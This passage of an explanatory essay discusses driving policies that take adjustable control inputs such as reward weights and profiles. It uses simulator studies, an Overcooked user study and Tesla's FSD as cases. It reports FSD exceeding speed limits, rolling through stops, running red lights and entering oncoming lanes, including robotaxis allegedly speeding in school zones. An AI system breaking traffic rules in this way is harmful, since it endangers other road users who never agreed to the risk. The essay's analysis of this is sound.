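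The explicit labels weren't essential, however. The effect also occurred when the two sets contained different kinds of questions and had no labels.

Like these labels, a control input tells the policy which behaviour to produce. Training an adjustable policy further at a single setting could therefore damage its behaviour at the others. Continuing to draw settings from the whole range would reduce this risk, because a policy that failed at any of them would lose reward.

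### A direct test for numerical settings

The experiments on wrong goals and policy selection used objects and written labels. No known experiment has run an equivalent test on a numerical control input, so we can only infer that the same failures would affect reward weights or driving settings. An agent might learn a number more easily than a written instruction because the number's meaning doesn't depend on wording. But it might also be more likely to ignore the number, which can be one value among hundreds in the observation.

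The example with cars and trucks could be turned into a direct test:

1. Train drivers in a simulator with low collision weights for small cars and high ones for trucks. In separate training runs, draw the weight independently of the vehicle in 0%, 2%, 20% or 100% of episodes. Repeat each run from several random starting points.
2. Test every policy in the same traffic with all four combinations of small car or truck and low or high weight.
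3. Measure the gaps that the driver accepts. Separately, record how often it crashes, leaves the road or gets stuck.
4. Change the weight halfway through some drives.

A truck may need a longer gap than a small car at any setting because it accelerates more slowly. We could measure how large this difference should be from the policy trained with fully independent weights. If a policy trained with linked weights drove competently but its gaps depended only on the vehicle, it would have learned the wrong meaning for its input. If it often crashed or got stuck in the unfamiliar combinations, it would have lost competence. The runs with 2% and 20% independent variation would show how much is enough.

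*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar test on policies that steer a simulated robot through a U-shaped maze. The policies received a direction as an input and reached the goal in 45.8% of runs. When the researchers reversed only the direction, the success rate fell to 0.2%, which shows that the policies were using it.

It would take less work to measure how much an action changes after a tiny change in the setting, as Zhou and colleagues did with goals. But this check could miss a policy that switches abruptly between two driving styles, because small changes would have no effect except near the switch. A test with widely separated settings would detect the switch.

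## Driving settings that users choose

Users may not choose the setting that works best, even if the agent responds correctly to its control input. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) studied how people use such control in Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two chefs put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it to customers. In the study, one chef was a person and the other was a trained policy.

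The policy took three reward weights as inputs, one for each job. During training, McDonald and Gonzalez drew each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a weight was as likely to discourage a job as to encourage it. Both chefs also earned 1 point for every dish delivered, regardless of the weights.

In the first experiment, 59 participants compared this policy, its weights all set to zero, with one trained by ordinary self-play. They couldn't see or change the weights. On four of the five kitchen layouts, teams delivered more dishes with the adjustable policy, and most participants preferred it. As in Gigaflow, random weights had given the policy more varied partners during training. On the fifth layout, one chef had to do all three jobs, so the weights added no variety to the other chef's behaviour, and the adjustable policy had no advantage.

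The second experiment had 116 participants, who earned a bonus for each dish. In some rounds, they could choose Discourage (−1), Neutral (0) or Encourage (1) for each of the partner's two settings, one for onions and one for plating and delivering. In other rounds, the partner's settings were random, and the program either displayed or hid them. After three rounds of each kind, participants chose a partner for a final round, and they most often picked the one they could control.

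They also rated their partner after each round on a 21-step scale. The table shows the estimated effect of each change on the ratings when everything else, including the team's score in the first two rows, stays the same.

| Change | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings displayed instead of hidden | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| Settings controlled by the participant instead of hidden | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
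| One more dish delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Seeing the settings made a partner seem more predictable, but the effects on the other two ratings were too small to distinguish from chance. Controlling the settings raised all three ratings, and it improved perceived effectiveness by about as much as 1.2 extra dishes would have.

Participants rated partners lower when the partners seemed to ignore their settings, especially settings the participants had chosen themselves. An unreliable control may therefore annoy users more than an unreliable agent with no control, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

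The paper doesn't compare average scores with and without control, so it can't show whether control helped teams deliver more dishes. The settings people chose suggest they weren't simply trying to maximise their score. On three layouts, they favoured encouraging one job and discouraging the other, even though other combinations scored as well or better. On a fourth, they were split between two combinations that both scored below the best one.

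McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that participants wanted a partner whose behaviour they could predict. Inexperience is another possible explanation, because participants had only three rounds to try the controls on each layout before their final choice.

### A car that takes its passenger's preferences

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a single policy to drive in CARLA with four adjustable weights that added up to 1, for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. The policy received forward-facing camera images in which every pixel was labelled, for example as road or vehicle.

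The aggressiveness reward favours hard acceleration and fast turning. The comfort reward penalises jerk and abrupt changes in steering or throttle, and the efficiency reward favours moderate speeds with little throttle.

The researchers tested each weight at six levels between 0 and 1, running 20 drives at each level with the other weights drawn at random. Raising the speed weight from 0 to 1 made the car faster on average. Raising the comfort weight made it slower and reduced jerk, while raising the aggressiveness weight increased both acceleration and jerk. Raising the efficiency weight reduced acceleration without significantly changing speed.

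The differences could be large. On a right turn at a junction, the car's sideways acceleration was 0.9 m/s² with all the weight on comfort, but peaked at 4.2 m/s² with all the weight on aggressiveness.

Because the weights add up to 1, these response curves don't isolate the effect of one weight. Raising the speed weight to 1 also set the comfort weight to 0, which may explain some of the increase in speed.

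The effect on safety is less clear. Surmann and colleagues conclude that the car adapted to its passenger while continuing to avoid collisions, but they report collision rates only as averages over 540 combinations of weights. These averages don't show whether choosing aggressiveness makes a crash more likely. The policy was also far from ready for real roads. On average, it completed 57% of its route and had a driving score of 42 out of 100, and the researchers ignored traffic lights.

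The reward limits what passengers can ask for. Whatever the four weights are, it includes penalties for collisions, leaving the road and exceeding the speed limit. The speed reward is also highest at a target speed based on the limit, so even putting all the weight on speed doesn't make speeding more attractive for its own sake. The penalties don't guarantee that the car will obey these rules.

### Tesla's rolling stops

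Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software has let drivers choose how the car behaves on public roads. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and intervene when necessary.

In October 2020, Tesla introduced an option that let cars roll slowly through some junctions without stopping. It withdrew the option in 2022 in a recall of 53,822 cars. Tesla described how the option worked in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a form it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. A car could roll through only if it met all of these conditions:

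1. The driver had enabled the option in the FSD profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. It detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
6. It had sufficient visibility.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less.

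Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). In the filing, Tesla acknowledged that entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision, but reported no known crashes or injuries. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* describes the recall as proactive. According to the filing, Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January to discuss the option and decided on the recall on 20 January. A software update then disabled it.

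A second recall, in February 2023, covered 362,758 cars. Fortune (2023) reported that FSD could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely and break speed limits. Removing the rolling-stop option had apparently not made every car stop fully.

### Mad Max and the missing speed cap

Earlier versions of FSD let drivers set a maximum speed. One owner's complaint to NHTSA, reproduced in vindecoder.site's *NHTSA ODI #11695916* (2025), gives 10% and 15% above the posted limit as examples. Version 14, released in 2025, removed this setting. The owner said the car now often sped on highways and changed lanes aggressively, even in the Standard profile.

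Drivers instead choose between five named profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). The profiles affect the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. Tesla added Mad Max in October 2025. In the release note, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Tesla promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", the next most aggressive profile.

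After social media users reported that cars in this mode could exceed speed limits, NHTSA asked Tesla for information. Shepardson (2025), in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla ‘Mad Max’ driver assistance mode*, reported that Tesla did not immediately comment. But the company had reposted a message that praised the mode for weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace" and recommended it to people running late.

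NHTSA had already opened a broader investigation of FSD that month. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million cars and lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries. In most of the reports, cars ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes.

By December, complaints and reports had risen to 80. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla for details of each incident, including the software version, the car's speed and any warnings to the driver. The letter doesn't mention driving profiles or speeding, so Tesla doesn't have to list which profile was active. Unless the vehicle logs that NHTSA also requested show the profile, the agency won't be able to compare violations between profiles. Tesla's answers were due in January 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*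 (2026) gave the company more time for some of them.

Complaints about speed continued in 2026. Police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the driver blamed the software. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* also describes a journalist who got a speeding ticket after FSD reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone in the Standard profile. In September, a Belgian road-safety group reported that FSD had exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested around Brussels (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). These cases don't show how much the choice of profile affects speed. Measuring that would require driving the same roads in similar traffic under each profile.

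### How a profile might work

Neither the release note nor NHTSA's documents explain how a profile affects the software. A profile could be an input to a neural network, like the reward weights in Gigaflow. It could also change limits in ordinary code that checks or selects the network's plans, or switch between separately trained networks. All these designs could produce the same driving, so owners can't tell from how their cars drive which one Tesla uses.

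The design affects what Tesla could promise. Ordinary code could enforce a maximum speed, like the cap on a simulated car's acceleration. If a profile were only an input to the network, Tesla would have to test it to find out its effects, and further training could change them. The profiles' behaviour does shift between updates. 凤凰网 reports that some owners find Standard too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit. Retraining could have caused these shifts, but so could changes to limits in the code.

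The rolling-stop option was easier to inspect than Mad Max. In its filing, Tesla listed exactly when the option could activate and how fast the car could go, but didn't describe the code behind these conditions. No comparable list is public for Mad Max, so drivers can judge it only by its name and a comparison with Hurry.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has rejected requests to restore the maximum speed. He called it an "anti pattern", a software term for a common solution that does more harm than good. According to 凤凰网, Tesla wants FSD to learn the preferences of the people in the car instead.

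With a fixed maximum, a car that sticks to one speed may fail to keep up with traffic, which TechRadar says frustrates many drivers. But owners argue that a profile should determine driving style and leave the speed to them. The two controls could be combined, so that the profile chooses a speed to suit the traffic and the driver's maximum caps it.

### The permitted range

Tesla decides which profiles drivers can choose and what each one does. Removing the maximum-speed setting gave the company more control, because drivers can no longer narrow the range of behaviour themselves. Regulators can also narrow it, as the rolling-stop recall shows. Surmann and colleagues offer another approach, in which the designer keeps legal limits out of the user's settings.

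The rolling-stop case suggests that a user's consent is not enough to make a setting acceptable. Tesla withdrew the option even though drivers had to switch it on and the company knew of no crashes. Other road users had not agreed to the extra risk.

However, a rule that every setting must keep the car within the law would affect many ordinary cruise-control systems as well as Mad Max, because they let drivers choose an illegal speed. It would also have ruled out the old FSD setting that allowed 10% above the limit. One could argue that a car should be able to match surrounding traffic that is slightly over the limit, but that argument is much weaker for a car that does 78 km/h where the limit is 50.

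Even if the law allowed some settings to exceed the limit, each would need its own tests, as the effort levels of language models do. To be 95% confident that a car breaks a particular rule less than once per 10,000 km, a regulator would have to drive about 30,000 km without a violation in each of the five profiles. The results might no longer apply after an update that changed how the profiles behave. Testing only the most aggressive profile could miss problems in the others, since BehaviorBench's Cautious drivers crashed slightly more often than its Normal ones.

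### Responsibility for a user's choice

NHTSA says the driver is "fully responsible" for driving the car and obeying traffic laws, and repeated this when asked about Mad Max. Police in Colorado took the same view. Tesla says FSD needs "active supervision" and doesn't make the car self-driving. A driver who chooses a fast profile and gets a speeding ticket therefore has to pay it.

This doesn't settle whether the car has a defect. NHTSA is investigating whether FSD can make unexpected moves that prevent drivers from supervising it properly. It also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time. The driver can therefore be responsible for a violation and the manufacturer for a car that made it hard to prevent.

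The case for holding the driver responsible is stronger for speeding than for sudden manoeuvres. A driver can see the speed rising and brake, but may have almost no time to react when the car turns into an oncoming lane. Still, a driver who has to correct the speed repeatedly gets little benefit from choosing a profile. 凤凰网 reports that some owners told Tesla they often switch FSD off because its speed doesn't match what they want.

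A driver's responsibility for choosing a setting also depends on how well they could have predicted its effects. Someone who sets a maximum of 15% above the speed limit knows that the car may speed and by roughly how much, but someone who selects Standard doesn't, particularly if an update has changed what Standard does since the last drive. A driver who selects Mad Max could hardly claim to have expected cautious driving, but the mode's name and Tesla's promotion of it could also count against the company in court. In Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny*, the insurance broker Gallagher called this "the language of a nuclear verdict", meaning a very large jury award.

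Making the driver responsible doesn't work when nobody in the car is driving. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected and lists no crashes. The petitioner's evidence includes three video links, and the agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, NHTSA can't blame the speeding on a passenger for failing to supervise the car. The same would apply if robotaxi companies let passengers choose a faster profile, because passengers could ask for more speed but couldn't brake.
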